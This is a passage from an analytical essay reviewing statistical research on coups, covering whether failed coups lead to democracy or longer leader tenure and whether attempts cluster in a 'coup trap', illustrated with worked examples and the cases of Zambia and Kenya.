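Suppose that half of all coup attempts succeed and that the pooled effect of an attempt is a 10-point increase in the risk of regime collapse. Successful coups could be adding 20 points and failed ones nothing. The pooled effect would be the same if successful coups added 26 points and failed ones subtracted 6, in which case defeating a coup would protect the regime. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to estimate the effect of failed attempts separately and account for years in which a regime faced both a failed and a successful attempt.

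The finding on democracy also depends on whether researchers compare each regime or each country with itself over time. Sixteen dictatorships since 1990 existed entirely within three years of a successful coup, so comparing each regime with itself can't show how a coup affected it. Half of these regimes democratized. Comparing each country with itself lets several of these cases count, and coups since the Cold War are then associated with democratization. But this evidence concerns successful coups, many of which created the short-lived regimes, so it doesn't show that failed coups lead to democracy.

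### Whether failed coups lead to democracy

The main argument that regimes collapse after failed coups comes from Thyne and Powell's *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2016), which treats a failed coup as a credible warning that a leader must reform to stay in power. A dictator who has just survived a coup attempt knows that some insiders want him gone and may try again. He may decide that an election is less dangerous, even if he has no sympathy for democracy. Losing an election is safer than being overthrown. Dahl and Gleditsch cite an estimate by the political scientist Michael Miller that about 37 percent of leaders who lose power irregularly are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2 percent of those who leave by regular means.

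Thyne and Powell found that a failed coup roughly doubled a dictatorship's chance of democratizing over the next three years, about the same effect as a successful coup. They accept that democracy remains unlikely even so. If 2 percent of dictatorships normally democratize each year, for example, doubling that rate means that about 12 percent will democratize within three years, rather than 6 percent.

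Their outcome measure also does not distinguish a dictatorship that becomes much harsher after a coup from one that does not change. It counts a country as having democratized once the country reaches +6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). *Good coup, bad coup* (2015), from the blog Predictive Heuristics, grouped Polity scores into categories and compared them over time. The most common result was no change in category, which followed about 41 percent of the 227 successful coups.

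A more basic problem is that military dictatorships have more coups than other dictatorships and are also more likely to democratize. When the regressions control for military rule, the link between coups and democratization is no longer reliable.

Jonathan Powell himself came to doubt the finding on failed coups. With Mwita Chacha and Gary Smith, he re-examined the 13 transitions to democracy that had followed a failed coup in the original data. Six of them had also followed a recent successful coup, and in five others a ruler had lost power in some other way.

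| Transition | Failed coup | How a ruler had fallen around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1958 | September 1958 | Mass protests |
| Dominican Republic 1962 | January 1962 | Assassination |
| Argentina 1973 | October 1971 | Coup |
| Portugal 1976 | November 1975 | Coup |
| Ghana 1979 | May 1979 | Coup |
| Bolivia 1982 | June 1981 | Coup |
| Philippines 1987 | July 1986 | Mass protests |
| Panama 1989 | March 1988 | American invasion |
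| Haiti 1990 | April 1989 | Coup |
| Zambia 1991 | June 1990 | None |
| Mali 1992 | July 1991 | Coup |
| Madagascar 1992 | July 1992 | None |
| Peru 2001 | October 2000 | Removal by parliament |

In seven of these countries, the old ruler was already out of power when the failed coup took place. In the Philippines, for example, the attempt was against Corazon Aquino, who had replaced the dictator Ferdinand Marcos months earlier, so Marcos can't have taken it as a warning to reform.

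The six transitions that also had a successful coup could account for the whole effect. If failed coups double the rate of democratization, about half of the 13 transitions would have happened anyway, which leaves only six or seven extra cases. This calculation is crude because it ignores the control variables, and because removing the six would also require removing cases that had a successful coup but no transition. The number of transitions after failed coups is also uncertain, since another measure of democracy gives 23 rather than 13.

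Powell and colleagues also found that some transitions had begun before the failed coup. The data record the year in which a country qualifies as a democracy, but the decision to hold elections may have been made much earlier. Army officers overthrew Mali's dictator in March 1991 and promised to hand power to civilians. That July the interior minister, Lamine Diabira, tried to seize power. The interim leader said Diabira did so because he opposed the handover. An elected president took office the following June. In the statistics, the failed coup appears to have helped bring democracy to Mali, although the army had already promised civilian rule and the plotters were apparently trying to prevent it.

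Madagascar is a similar case, though the event there may not have been a coup attempt. An armed group took over a radio station in July 1992, about a month before elections that the government had already scheduled. Early reports described the group's members as soldiers, but later ones identified them as followers of a radical preacher. If so, they were not state insiders, and the president had little reason to see their failure as a warning about his own army.

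Of the 13 transitions, only Zambia's therefore remains a good candidate for Thyne and Powell's argument.

Powell and colleagues conclude that a failed coup usually reinforces the course a government was already on, because it gives reformers and aspiring dictators alike an excuse to remove opponents. In Burkina Faso, protesters and the army drove out the longtime ruler Blaise Compaoré in 2014, and an interim government scheduled elections for October 2015. A month before the vote, a faction of the presidential guard arrested the interim president and prime minister. The plotters surrendered after about a week, under pressure from protesters, foreign governments and the rest of the army. Parliament quickly dissolved the guard, and the elections took place in November. The failed coup helped the transition because it led to the removal of an armed group that could have tried to stop it again.

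This account of Burkina Faso is plausible but hard to test as a general rule, because scholars usually decide what course a government was on after they know where it ended up. Powell and colleagues also traced African transitions to democracy and added one detailed case of growing dictatorship, so they did not count how often a failed coup changed a government's course. One may have done so in Equatorial Guinea. Dahl and Gleditsch note that the country stood at +2 on the Polity scale before a failed coup in 1969 and at −7 afterwards, when President Nguema had suspended the constitution and begun to rule by decree. It is difficult to know whether the coup attempt changed his plans or merely gave him an excuse.

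### Zambia in 1990 and Kenya in 1982

Zambia is the best evidence that a failed coup can push a ruler toward democracy. Before the coup attempt, security forces had arrested more than 500 people and killed nearly 30 in protests over food prices, and President Kaunda had promised a referendum on whether to keep the one-party state. After the coup failed, he dropped the referendum and agreed to a multiparty election. He and his party lost heavily, which ended the regime that had governed since independence.

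If a failed coup merely reinforced existing policy, the referendum should have gone ahead. Kaunda instead conceded more than he had promised, which Powell and colleagues accept as some evidence that the coup changed his policy. But the protests had already forced one concession out of him. His policy in June 1990 is also unclear, because he was offering a vote while his forces shot demonstrators. If he had responded to the coup with mass arrests, that too could have been called a continuation of his earlier policy.

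Kaunda lost the election in October 1991, sixteen months after the failed coup, which left plenty of time for protesters, foreign lenders and a growing opposition to influence him. Powell and colleagues write at one point that he lost just four months after the coup, but their table dates the transition to 1991.

Kenya had the opposite outcome. On 1 August 1982, junior members of the air force took over the airport, the central bank, the main post office and the national broadcaster in Nairobi. They announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi and accused his government of corruption, tribalism and eroding civil liberties. The rebels were badly organized and soon turned to looting, and loyal troops defeated them within a day.

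Moi then removed the heads of the air force, the police and the paramilitary police. His government detained opposition politicians and ended parliament's right to obtain information from the president's office. He also moved against Charles Njonjo, a powerful minister and former ally with influence over the security services. Moi's allies began to suggest that Njonjo was a traitor, and by mid-1983 he had lost his place in the cabinet, the ruling party and parliament. Moi held early elections in September 1983. Many of Njonjo's supporters lost their seats, some to challengers whom party officials had openly backed.

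Kenya fits the idea of reinforcement well. It had been a one-party state in practice since the 1960s, though voters could still remove individual members of parliament. Two months before the coup attempt, Moi's government wrote one-party rule into the constitution, which was one of the plotters' grievances. Powell and colleagues think that Moi could not have gained so much power so quickly without the coup attempt. That seems right for the purge of the security forces, but it is less certain for the attack on parliament and the opposition, which had started earlier and might well have continued anyway.

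Researchers could also easily misread this case in a statistical study. If they counted the early elections of 1983 as a sign of reform, they would record a liberalization after the failed coup, although Moi used the elections to tighten his control. If they looked only at whether the regime survived, they would record no change and miss how far power had shifted toward him.

Kenya's crackdown may not be typical. Across dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, repression was slightly lower in the year after a failed coup than in the year before, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison leaves out the year of the coup, when a crackdown would often be at its worst. Records of killings by governments and their supporters fill part of that gap for 30 failed coups between 1990 and 2014. These killings increased in the twelve months after several of the coups, but the typical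 change was zero.

### Coups during mass protests

Dahl and Gleditsch think the contrast between countries such as Zambia and Kenya depends largely on whether the ruler also faces a mass movement. A dictator whose only problem is disloyal officers can purge them or buy them off. If crowds are also demanding change, he can't be sure his remaining troops would fire on them. Offering reforms may then be safer, and might win him allies against the plotters.

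Dahl and Gleditsch tested this on changes in Polity scores around the world between 1950 and 2019, including changes too small to turn a dictatorship into a democracy. They defined mobilization as a nonviolent campaign for regime change with more than 1,000 participants. They also checked exact dates so that a coup could not count as the cause of a political change from earlier in the same year. However, reforms that a government promised before a coup and carried out afterward would still appear to result from it.

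They also assumed that the influence of a coup or a protest movement fades by half every two years:

Remaining influence after t years = 2^(−t/2)

About 71 percent of an event's influence remains after one year and 25 percent after four. This lets a coup and a protest movement reinforce each other even if they happen a year or two apart, which is useful because only 13 percent of coups took place in the same calendar year as mass mobilization, while about 40 percent took place within four years of it.

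The next table adds up their estimates for non-democracies, assuming that the coup and the mobilization happen at the same time.

| Situation | Estimated change in Polity score in the first year |
|---|---|
| Successful coup, no mobilization | −1.0 |
| Failed coup, no mobilization | 0.0 |
| Mobilization, no coup | +1.1 |
| Successful coup with mobilization | +1.7 |
| Failed coup with mobilization | +2.3 |

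A failed coup on its own had no measurable effect on democracy. This fits poorly with Thyne and Powell's finding of a general push toward democracy, though the average could also be zero because some countries liberalized while others became harsher. A failed coup combined with mobilization was associated with about twice as much movement toward democracy as mobilization alone (Dahl and Gleditsch put the difference at almost 80 percent in their text). The predicted gain over four years is around 6 points, which would take a country from the middle of the scale to Thyne and Powell's threshold for democracy.

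The finding that failed coups do little by themselves held up in every version of the analysis. The larger effect during mobilization is less certain. It appeared at every assumed rate of fading, but with fixed time windows it was significant only for the shortest one. It was also not consistently significant when countries were left out one at a time. The data contain 93 cases of a coup with mobilization in the same or the previous year, including successful coups.

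Even a reliable statistical link would not show that the coup contributed to the outcome. Officers are more likely to attempt a coup when large crowds are already demanding change, so failed coups may tend to occur during the strongest protest movements, which were the most likely to succeed even without a coup. Dahl and Gleditsch found only three cases in which a movement emerged after a coup in the same calendar year without earlier mobilization. The protests came first in most of the other cases, including Zambia.

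## Whether surviving leaders stay in office longer

Counts of regime collapse are a poor guide to how long the leader himself stays in office. Among autocrats who survive a coup attempt, those who punish it more severely tend to stay in office longer. It is much less clear whether surviving an attempt leaves a leader more secure than he would have been if there had been no attempt.

President Moi of Kenya governed for another twenty years after the 1982 coup attempt, and his purge of the security forces may have helped. But the attempt was so weak that he may have been secure enough to last anyway. One leader's career can't settle this, so researchers use a survival model to compare many leaders.

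### How a survival model works

A survival model estimates how much some feature of leaders, such as a severe purge, multiplies their hazard of losing office. Suppose that leaders who respond mildly to a failed coup have a 20 percent chance of losing office each year, and that the hazard ratio for a severe purge is 0.5. Leaders who purge severely then have a 10 percent chance each year, and the shares still in office after five years are:

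Mild response: (1 − 0.20)⁵ ≈ 0.33

Severe purge: (1 − 0.10)⁵ ≈ 0.59

Half of the leaders in the mild group lose office within a little over three years, and half of those in the severe group within about six and a half. Within five years, 67 percent of the mild group and 41 percent of the severe group have lost office, so a hazard ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half as many leaders fall over the whole period.

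Researchers start from the other end. They know who left office and when, and have to work out the ratio. A widely used method, the Cox model, does this one exit at a time. Suppose that a leader falls three years after his failed coup, and that ten leaders, including him, had lasted that long. Six of the ten responded mildly and four purged severely. If purges make no difference, there is a 40 percent chance that the one who fell was a severe purger. If the hazard ratio is 0.5, each severe purger counts for half as much, and the chance is:

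(4 × 0.5) / (6 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.25

Researchers repeat this calculation for every exit and choose the ratio that makes the actual pattern of exits most likely.

Control variables multiply the hazard further. If leaders of poor countries have 1.5 times the usual hazard, a leader of a poor country who purges severely has a yearly risk of 20 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 15 percent. The ratio for purges then compares leaders of equally rich countries. This ratio can also differ between groups, so a purge might halve the hazard for autocrats and leave it unchanged for democratic leaders.

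### Severe purges and longer tenures

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, studied whether purges help leaders who survive a coup attempt stay in office longer. They expected purges to help by removing known and potential rivals and by frightening anyone else considering a coup. They built a dataset of how severely each leader punished the attempt, then related that severity to how long the leader stayed in office.

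Autocrats who carried out more severe purges stayed in office longer. Democratic leaders did not stay longer after purging, and changes in military spending did not lengthen tenure either. The study's abstract gives the direction of these results but not their size, so the extra time in office associated with a severe purge could be a few months or many years.

The result may also depend on how researchers measure severity. Easton and Siverson measure the level of punishment. Koga, in her work on dictators, ranks purges by their most senior victims, from ordinary soldiers up to the army chief of staff. Shooting ten sergeants might score higher than retiring the army chief on the first measure but lower on the second. The retirement may do more to prevent a coup, because sergeants rarely command enough troops to carry one out.

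The difference between autocrats and democratic leaders makes sense given how each group usually loses power. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, point out that democratic leaders stay in power by winning enough votes, whereas autocrats need a coalition of soldiers, elites and members of the public strong enough to defeat any rival coalition. Purging the army does little to help a leader win an election. If a democratic leader has a 20 percent annual chance of losing office through ordinary politics and a 2 percent annual chance of falling to a coup, a purge that halves the coup risk lowers the total only from 22 to 21 percent. For an autocrat with a 10 percent coup risk and a 4 percent risk of losing power in other ways, the same purge lowers the total from 14 to 9 percent.

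So the purge could work equally well against coups in both countries, and its effect could still show up in the data only for autocrats. Researchers also have fewer democratic survivors to study, since most coup attempts take place in dictatorships, and a small sample can hide a real effect. An elected leader who purges severely enough may also stop being democratic. If researchers classified countries after the purge instead of before the coup attempt, some of the harshest elected leaders would be counted as autocrats.

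The finding on military spending is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Koga estimated that dictators with military budgets twice as large had roughly 9 percent lower odds of falling to a coup. However, she looked at the size of the budget across all dictators, while Easton and Siverson looked at changes in spending by leaders who had just survived an attempt. A generous budget over many years may keep officers content, but a sudden increase may show them that the leader is afraid. The leaders in the most danger may also increase spending the most, which would make the increases look useless even if they helped.

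Easton and Siverson compare survivors only with other survivors, so their result can't show whether surviving a coup attempt lengthens or shortens a leader's time in office. Suppose again that severe purgers lose office at 10 percent a year and mild ones at 20 percent. The hazard ratio for purges is 0.5, whatever the rate among similar leaders who have not faced a coup attempt. If that rate is 5 percent, even the harshest survivors are worse off than if nobody had attacked them, but if it is 25 percent, even the mildest are better off.

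### Comparing survivors with leaders who have not faced a coup

Koga comes closest to making the missing comparison. Her data cover about 430 dictators in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003, with one record for each year a dictator was in power. She tested whether dictators who had already defeated a coup were less likely to fall to a later one than those who had not. Her controls include national income, military spending, the type of dictatorship, how the dictator took power and how long he had ruled.

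Controlling for time in power mattered. Failed coups were most common in a dictator's second year, and dictators who had not taken power in a coup were also most likely to be overthrown at the start of their rule. Without this control, the analysis would compare new, vulnerable survivors with rulers who had been in place for decades.

The odds of being overthrown were about half as high (0.47 times) for dictators who had defeated a coup, but this estimate is very uncertain. The average dictator had about a 4 percent chance of falling to a coup each year. Halving the odds would reduce that to about 2 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 percent to 8 percent. The data are therefore consistent with anything from almost complete protection to a doubling of the risk. Adding a control for ethnic divisions within the elite gives a similar and equally uncertain result.

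Koga's theory also predicts that the protection fades over time. The estimate is in the predicted direction but is close to zero and just as imprecise. Dictators who had defeated a coup were more likely to face another failed coup over the next few years, but no more likely to face a successful one. Koga sees this as more support for her theory.

Lasting differences between countries could still distort the comparison. When Koga studied which dictators fell to coups, she left out country fixed effects because they would have removed every country where no dictator fell that way, about half of the sample. She used random effects, which let baseline risk differ between countries but assume that those differences are unrelated to the factors being studied. That assumption is questionable for failed coups, because they happen mostly in countries where coups are already likely.

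Koga's result also covers only removal by coup. She cites Svolik's figures, which show that coups removed 205 (68 percent) of the 303 dictators who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The rest lost power through popular uprisings, transitions to democracy, assassination or foreign intervention. Kaunda of Zambia survived a coup attempt and lost an election the next year, so he would count as a success in a study of coups but a failure in a study of tenure.

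Harsh purges may reduce a leader's risk of a coup while increasing the risk of a revolution. In *Tenure through Tyranny?*, Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2021) studied leaders in 69 African and Latin American countries from 1990 to 2006, using monthly data. They estimated how much repression a government would normally use against a given level of dissent, then measured how far each government departed from that estimate. Leaders who repressed much less than expected were more likely to fall to a coup, and those who repressed much more were more likely to fall to a revolution.

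Davenport and colleagues studied repression of dissidents, so their result may not apply to purges of officers. If it does, a study that counts only coups will overstate how safe severe leaders are. Davenport and colleagues cite mixed findings from earlier research. In one study, physical repression had no significant effect on leaders' survival, and in another it reduced the risk of removal in some circumstances.

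Recent work on leaders' tenure has mostly addressed other questions. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* compares leaders who came to power in a coup with those who extended their own rule illegally, and finds that the second group generally lasts longer. Olar and Baturo (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, treat dictators as managers who routinely appoint, promote, demote and dismiss members of their coalitions. A leader who survives a coup attempt can likewise weaken a rival without purging him, for example by moving him to a harmless post, and a study that counts only purges would class that leader as lenient.

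### Whether secure leaders purge more

Severe purges could go with longer tenure even if they do nothing to protect the leader, because leaders who are already secure can afford to be harsher. Imagine 100 survivors, half of them strong, with a 10 percent yearly chance of losing office, and half weak, with a 30 percent chance. Forty of the strong leaders purge severely, but only ten of the weak ones dare to. The purges have no effect on anyone's prospects. The average hazards are:

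Severe purgers: (40 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.30) / 50 = 0.14

Mild purgers: (10 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.30) / 50 = 0.26

The hazard ratio is 0.54, so it looks as though a useless purge has cut the risk almost in half.

Several studies suggest that secure leaders act more freely against their armies. In *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, Sudduth (2017) estimated coup risk by combining several signs that an army was willing and able to organize a coup. She found that leaders made less effort at coup-proofing as the risk rose, which fits her view that they avoid provoking officers strong enough to retaliate. Despite its title, the paper does not measure how long leaders last.

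Koga found the same pattern for purges. A dictator whose estimated chance of falling to a coup was 4 percent had about a 5 percent chance of purging the military that year, but this fell to about 4 percent when the coup risk rose to 10 percent. The drop was largest for purges of the most senior officers, while purges limited to ordinary soldiers hardly changed. The most serious purges therefore depended most on the dictator being safe, which would make the leaders who carried them out look durable.

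But the bias in Koga's figures is small. If two equally large groups of dictators had her two levels of risk, those who purge would have an average coup risk of about 6.7 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for those who do not, a hazard ratio of about 0.95. This pattern alone could explain a small effect in Easton and Siverson's study, but not a large one.

The true bias may be larger, because Koga estimated danger from things outsiders can measure, such as military spending and the presence of a political party. A dictator knows more, perhaps including which brigade commanders hesitated on the night of the coup and which rushed to defend him, and he can use this to decide how extensively to purge. Koga's figures also describe all dictators, and the link between safety and purging could be stronger right after an attempt, when a dictator has just seen who will fight for him.

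How a leader came to power is one observable sign of strength. Sudduth and Bell estimate that dictators who overthrew an entire regime were three to five times less likely to be forced from power than those who took over irregularly within the existing regime, for example by pushing aside a colleague. Dictators who overthrew a regime had shown that they had a strong coalition, but their advantage faded as alliances changed, and it did not protect them against assassins.

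The same leaders may find it easier to purge. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, argue that dictators who seize power by overthrowing a regime are better able than others to remove members of the elite, because they have just demonstrated their strength. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in Iraq in 1968 and within a few years had forced out both generals who had been his main partners in the coup. If leaders like al-Bakr later survive an attempt, purge severely and stay in power, this may be at least partly because of the strength that brought them to power. A study of purges should therefore compare leaders who came to power in the same way. Goldring and Matthews describe Easton and Siverson's result only as initial evidence that purges extend a dictator's tenure.

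### Leaders who fall before they can purge

A second source of error, unrelated to strength, is that purges take time. A leader who loses office quickly may do so before carrying one out. He then counts as a leader who did not purge, and his short tenure lowers the average for that group.

Suppose that 100 leaders survive coups and that purges have no effect. Twenty of them lose office during the first year, after six months on average, before they have purged anyone. Of the other 80, half carry out a purge at the end of the first year and half do not. All 80 stay in power for another five years on average. The average time in office after the coup is:

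Purgers: 1 + 5 = 6 years

Non-purgers: (20 × 0.5 + 40 × 6) / 60 ≈ 4.2 years

The purgers appear to last almost two years longer because they had to survive the first year to join the group, while the other group includes everyone who fell during that year. Researchers can avoid this error by counting a leader as a purger only from the day he purges. They can also measure every leader's survival from the end of the first year, and both groups then last another five years. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* includes the time-dependent Cox model among its methods, which allows a leader to change groups partway through his tenure.

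The same problem can affect measures of how severe a purge was. A leader who falls three weeks after a coup attempt may only have had time to arrest the plotters, while one who lasts a year can put them on trial, execute them and dismiss their friends. The second leader's purge looks more severe partly because he had more time to carry it out.

How much this affects Easton and Siverson's result depends on how long after an attempt they counted punishments. The error would be small if they counted only the first few weeks, but Koga's data suggest that it could grow considerably over a longer period. About 80 percent of military purges one year after a failed coup were carried out to punish plotters, compared with 36 percent after two years and none after that. Yet dictators who had defeated a coup remained more likely than others to purge their militaries for about eight years, and only leaders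 still in office can carry out those later purges.

Koga's yearly records avoid most of this problem, because a dictator counts as a purger only in years when he purges. In one version of her model, the odds of falling to a coup were about 1.5 times as high in those years, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 3. This estimate gives no sign that purges protect dictators in the short run, but it does not rule that out. It also fits Koga's argument that a purge is dangerous at first but makes the dictator safer later. A fair test of Easton and Siverson's result would have to follow leaders for several years after the purge.

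### What comparison would answer the question

To find out whether surviving a coup attempt lengthens a leader's tenure, researchers would need to pair each survivor with a similar leader who had not faced an attempt by the date of the failed coup. The two should have ruled for about the same time, come to power in the same way, and governed countries with similar incomes, institutions and histories of coups. The study should measure how long both stay in office from that date, count every way of losing office, and report removals by coup separately.

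The phrase "by that date" is essential because the comparison group has to include leaders whose first coup attempt came later and succeeded. Using only leaders who never faced an attempt would exclude everyone who fell to one, making the group look safer than it really was. Koga's yearly data are a good basis for this comparison because they include leaders whose first attempt came later.

Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, studied how coups affect economic growth by comparing countries where coups succeeded with countries where they failed, and also by matching similar countries. The first method wouldn't work for studying how long leaders stay in office, since a successful coup ends the leader's tenure. Matching would work, although it can't fully correct for the fact that weak leaders are more likely to be overthrown and strong ones to survive. Researchers could reduce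 that problem by looking separately at coups that failed through obvious bad luck.

Even a well-designed study would struggle to detect a modest effect. With two equally large groups and the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of exits from office needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given hazard ratio is roughly:

Exits needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln hazard ratio)²

A study would need about 65 exits to detect an effect if surviving a coup halves the hazard of losing office, and about 630 if it lowers the hazard by a fifth. Powell and Thyne's list contained 246 failed coups in the 2024 count, so pairing each one with a single comparison leader would give fewer than 500 exits even if every leader eventually lost office. Some leaders survived several attempts, which reduces the number further. Adding more comparison leaders for each survivor would help only up to a point, because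 the number of survivors would stay the same.

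## Statistical studies of repeated attempts

Coup attempts tend to cluster. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, counted 465 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2011. Of these, 14 percent came in a year when the same country had already had one. If attempts fell at random across countries and years, the figure would be about 2 percent.

This coup trap may arise because each attempt makes another more likely, or only because some countries are more prone to coups. If attempts do raise the risk, a government that has just defeated its first one is in more danger than before; otherwise, it has only learned how much danger it was already in.

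### Which events the studies count

Much of the evidence for the coup trap comes from successful coups. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that governments were more likely to be overthrown in a coup if the country had already had one. Poverty also made coups much more likely, but they found little sign that coups slowed income growth. This counts against one simple version of the trap, in which a coup leads to another by making the country poorer.

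Collier and Hoeffler (2006), in *Grand Extortion*, also based their global estimates on successful coups. A country with average characteristics had a 1.57 percent chance of a coup each year. One year after a coup, the risk was 164 percent higher, or about 4.1 percent. They write that after ten years the risk "falls back by 73%". This probably means it was still 73 percent above average, or about 2.7 percent, since most countries have gone longer than ten years without a coup.

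In *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014) studied 18 Latin American countries over the twentieth century and found that recent experience with military coups made presidents more likely to be overthrown. The outcome they measured was a successful overthrow, but the "recent experience" could include failed coups.

Collier and Hoeffler's earlier paper on Africa, from 2005, includes the broadest mix of events. It counts 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups all as plots. Failed attempts make up only about a third of the total, and the government was often the only source for the largest group, the plots that went no further. Including those plots could itself create clusters, because a ruler who has just uncovered one plot may look harder for others, or announce several over the course of a long purge. But the time since the last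 event was still a significant predictor when Collier and Hoeffler looked only at attempts, and when they looked only at successes.

| Study | Coverage | Earlier event | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Londregan and Poole | 121 countries, 1950 to 1982 | Success | Success |
| Collier and Hoeffler (2005) | Africa, 1960 to 2001 | Plot, failure or success | Plot, failure or success |
| Collier and Hoeffler (2006), global results | World, to 2003 | Success | Success |
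| Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán | 18 Latin American countries, twentieth century | Coups, possibly including failures | Success |
| Gassebner and colleagues | 164 countries, 1952 to 2011 | Failure or success | Failure or success |
| Koga | Dictators in 111 countries, 1969 to 2003 | Failure and success, entered separately | Failure, success, or either |

The coup trap is useful for forecasting, whatever its cause. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?*, from the London School of Economics, associates a coup in the past five years with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. The strongest predictor was the military's influence in government, more than six times as important as the next variable. Military influence often lasts for decades, so its predictive power seems to reflect a country's underlying proneness to coups more than the aftereffects of a past one, although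 in some countries the army gained its influence through an earlier coup.

### How the African estimate works

Collier and Hoeffler found that the average African country had a 10.4 percent risk of a plot each year, and that doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk by 62.7 percent. Doubling income per person cut it by only 14.3 percent.

They divided each year into five periods of 73 days, because the busiest years had five events. Burkina Faso had three plots, a failed attempt and a successful coup in 1983, and Togo had five attempts in 1991. The average country had a 2.17 percent risk of a plot in each period, so its risk over a year was:

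1 − (1 − 0.0217)⁵ ≈ 0.104

Their model, a probit, gives each country a score and converts it into a probability using the bell curve. The risk is the share of the curve that lies below the score. A score of −2.02 corresponds to a risk of 2.17 percent, and every day since the last plot lowers the score by about 0.0001. The average gap was 3,171 days, or almost nine years. Doubling it adds another 3,171 days:

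New score = −2.02 − (3,171 × 0.0001) ≈ −2.34

A score of −2.34 corresponds to a risk of about 0.97 percent, which is 55 percent lower than before. The published reduction is 62.7 percent, and the difference comes from rounding. If each day lowers the score by 0.00012, which also rounds to 0.0001, the reduction is almost exactly 62.7 percent.

The 62.7 percent figure applies only to a country that starts from the average gap. Going from one year since the last plot to two also doubles the gap, but it adds only 365 days and lowers the risk by about 9 percent. The model implies a yearly risk of roughly 23 percent just after a plot, 10 percent after nine years without one and 4 percent after seventeen. The risk falls slowly, so a government that has gone two years without a plot has little reason to feel secure.

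The result held up when Collier and Hoeffler switched to yearly data and tried three other statistical models. The time since the last plot was the only variable that stayed clearly significant in all of them. However, the longest gap in the data is almost 44 years, about as long as the whole period covered, so the long gaps probably include countries that had no recorded plot. Part of the apparent decline may therefore reflect a difference between troubled and peaceful countries.

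### Countries that were at risk all along

A coup trap can appear in the data even if no attempt affects the next one. Suppose that half of 1,000 countries have a 2 percent risk of an attempt every year, the other half have a 20 percent risk, and these risks never change.

In the first year, 10 of the low-risk countries and 100 of the high-risk countries have an attempt. The risk for these 110 countries in the following year is:

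(100 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.02) / 110 ≈ 0.184

The other 890 countries had a quiet year. Of these, 400 are high-risk and 490 are low-risk, so their risk in the following year is:

(400 × 0.20 + 490 × 0.02) / 890 ≈ 0.101

Countries that have just had an attempt therefore have an 18.4 percent risk, compared with 10.1 percent for the others. A researcher who could not tell which countries were high-risk might conclude that an attempt nearly doubles the risk.

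Collier and Hoeffler accept that unmeasured differences between countries could be a problem, but they argue that these differences can't explain the trap because they are fixed, while the risk fades. In the 2005 paper they also say that the trap is not a fixed effect, though none of the published tables tests this.

The argument from fading is wrong, because the risk also fades in the example, where nothing about any country ever changes. The longer a country goes without another attempt, the more likely it is to be a low-risk one. The next table compares the yearly risks implied by the African estimate with those in the example.

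| Quiet years since the last event | African estimate | Example with fixed risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 18% |
| 9 | 10% | 13% |
| 17 | 4% | 6% |

The two columns look much alike, even though the example has no aftereffect. The example somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Collier and Hoeffler control for income, growth and ethnic makeup, so only differences that these variables miss could make a trap appear where there is none. But those differences include the army's political traditions and the strength of civilian institutions, which could easily make one country several times as coup-prone as another with the same income.

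If the coup trap is an aftereffect of earlier attempts, the risk declines because each year without another attempt makes a country safer, but if some countries were simply more prone to coups all along, those years are only evidence that a country was fairly safe to begin with.

Some measures of coup risk have the coup trap built in, so they can't be used to test it. Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer based a well-known index on the strength of civil society, the government's legitimacy and whether the country had recent coups. Koga explains that they put the three components on a common scale and add them with equal weight. A country that is average on the first two but two standard deviations above average for recent coups therefore gets the same score as one with an average coup history that is one standard deviation worse than average on both of the others. Koga objects that there is no good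 reason to weight them equally. The index also can't show whether coups cause further coups, because having a coup automatically raises a country's score.

### Comparing each country with itself

In the example where each country's risk stays constant, a fixed-effects model would show no coup trap, because a high-risk country has a 20 percent risk whether or not it had an attempt the year before.

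Gassebner and colleagues conducted the most extensive test with fixed effects. They collected 66 factors that earlier studies had used to explain coup attempts and ran more than three million regressions on monthly data. Every regression included the same seven core variables. One of these recorded whether the country had ever had a coup, and three were terms for the time since the latest one. They then added every possible combination of up to three of the other 59 factors. They called a factor robust if at least 90 percent of the combined distribution of its estimates was on the same side of zero.

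All four coup-history variables passed when the regressions controlled only for the region of the world, but failed when each country was compared with itself. With only the regional control, an earlier coup was associated with a monthly risk about 1.3 percentage points higher, before accounting for the time since the last one. In the within-country comparison, the average estimate for an earlier coup fell to slightly below zero. Some combinations of other factors in the regression made an earlier coup look significantly dangerous, while others made it look significantly protective.

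This suggests that much of the coup trap, though not necessarily all of it, reflects countries' underlying proneness to coups. A country has its first coup only once, which leaves little to compare within each country. The three terms for time since the last coup remained significant as a group in most of the regressions, so the risk seems to depend on how recent the last attempt was, even within a single country.

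Fixed effects can also hide a real aftereffect. A country might have ten years of data and one attempt, in the fourth year. The fifth year is the only one that follows an attempt, and it has none. Eight other years follow a year without an attempt, and one of them has an attempt. The country's risk appears to be 0 percent after an attempt and 12.5 percent otherwise, even if the timing was pure chance. Attempts seem to reduce later risk because an attempt can't count as its own successor. This bias is roughly 1 divided by the number of years, so about 10 percentage points with ten years of data but less than 2 points with sixty. Londregan and Poole refer to a 1981 article by the economist Stephen Nickell that analyzes this problem.

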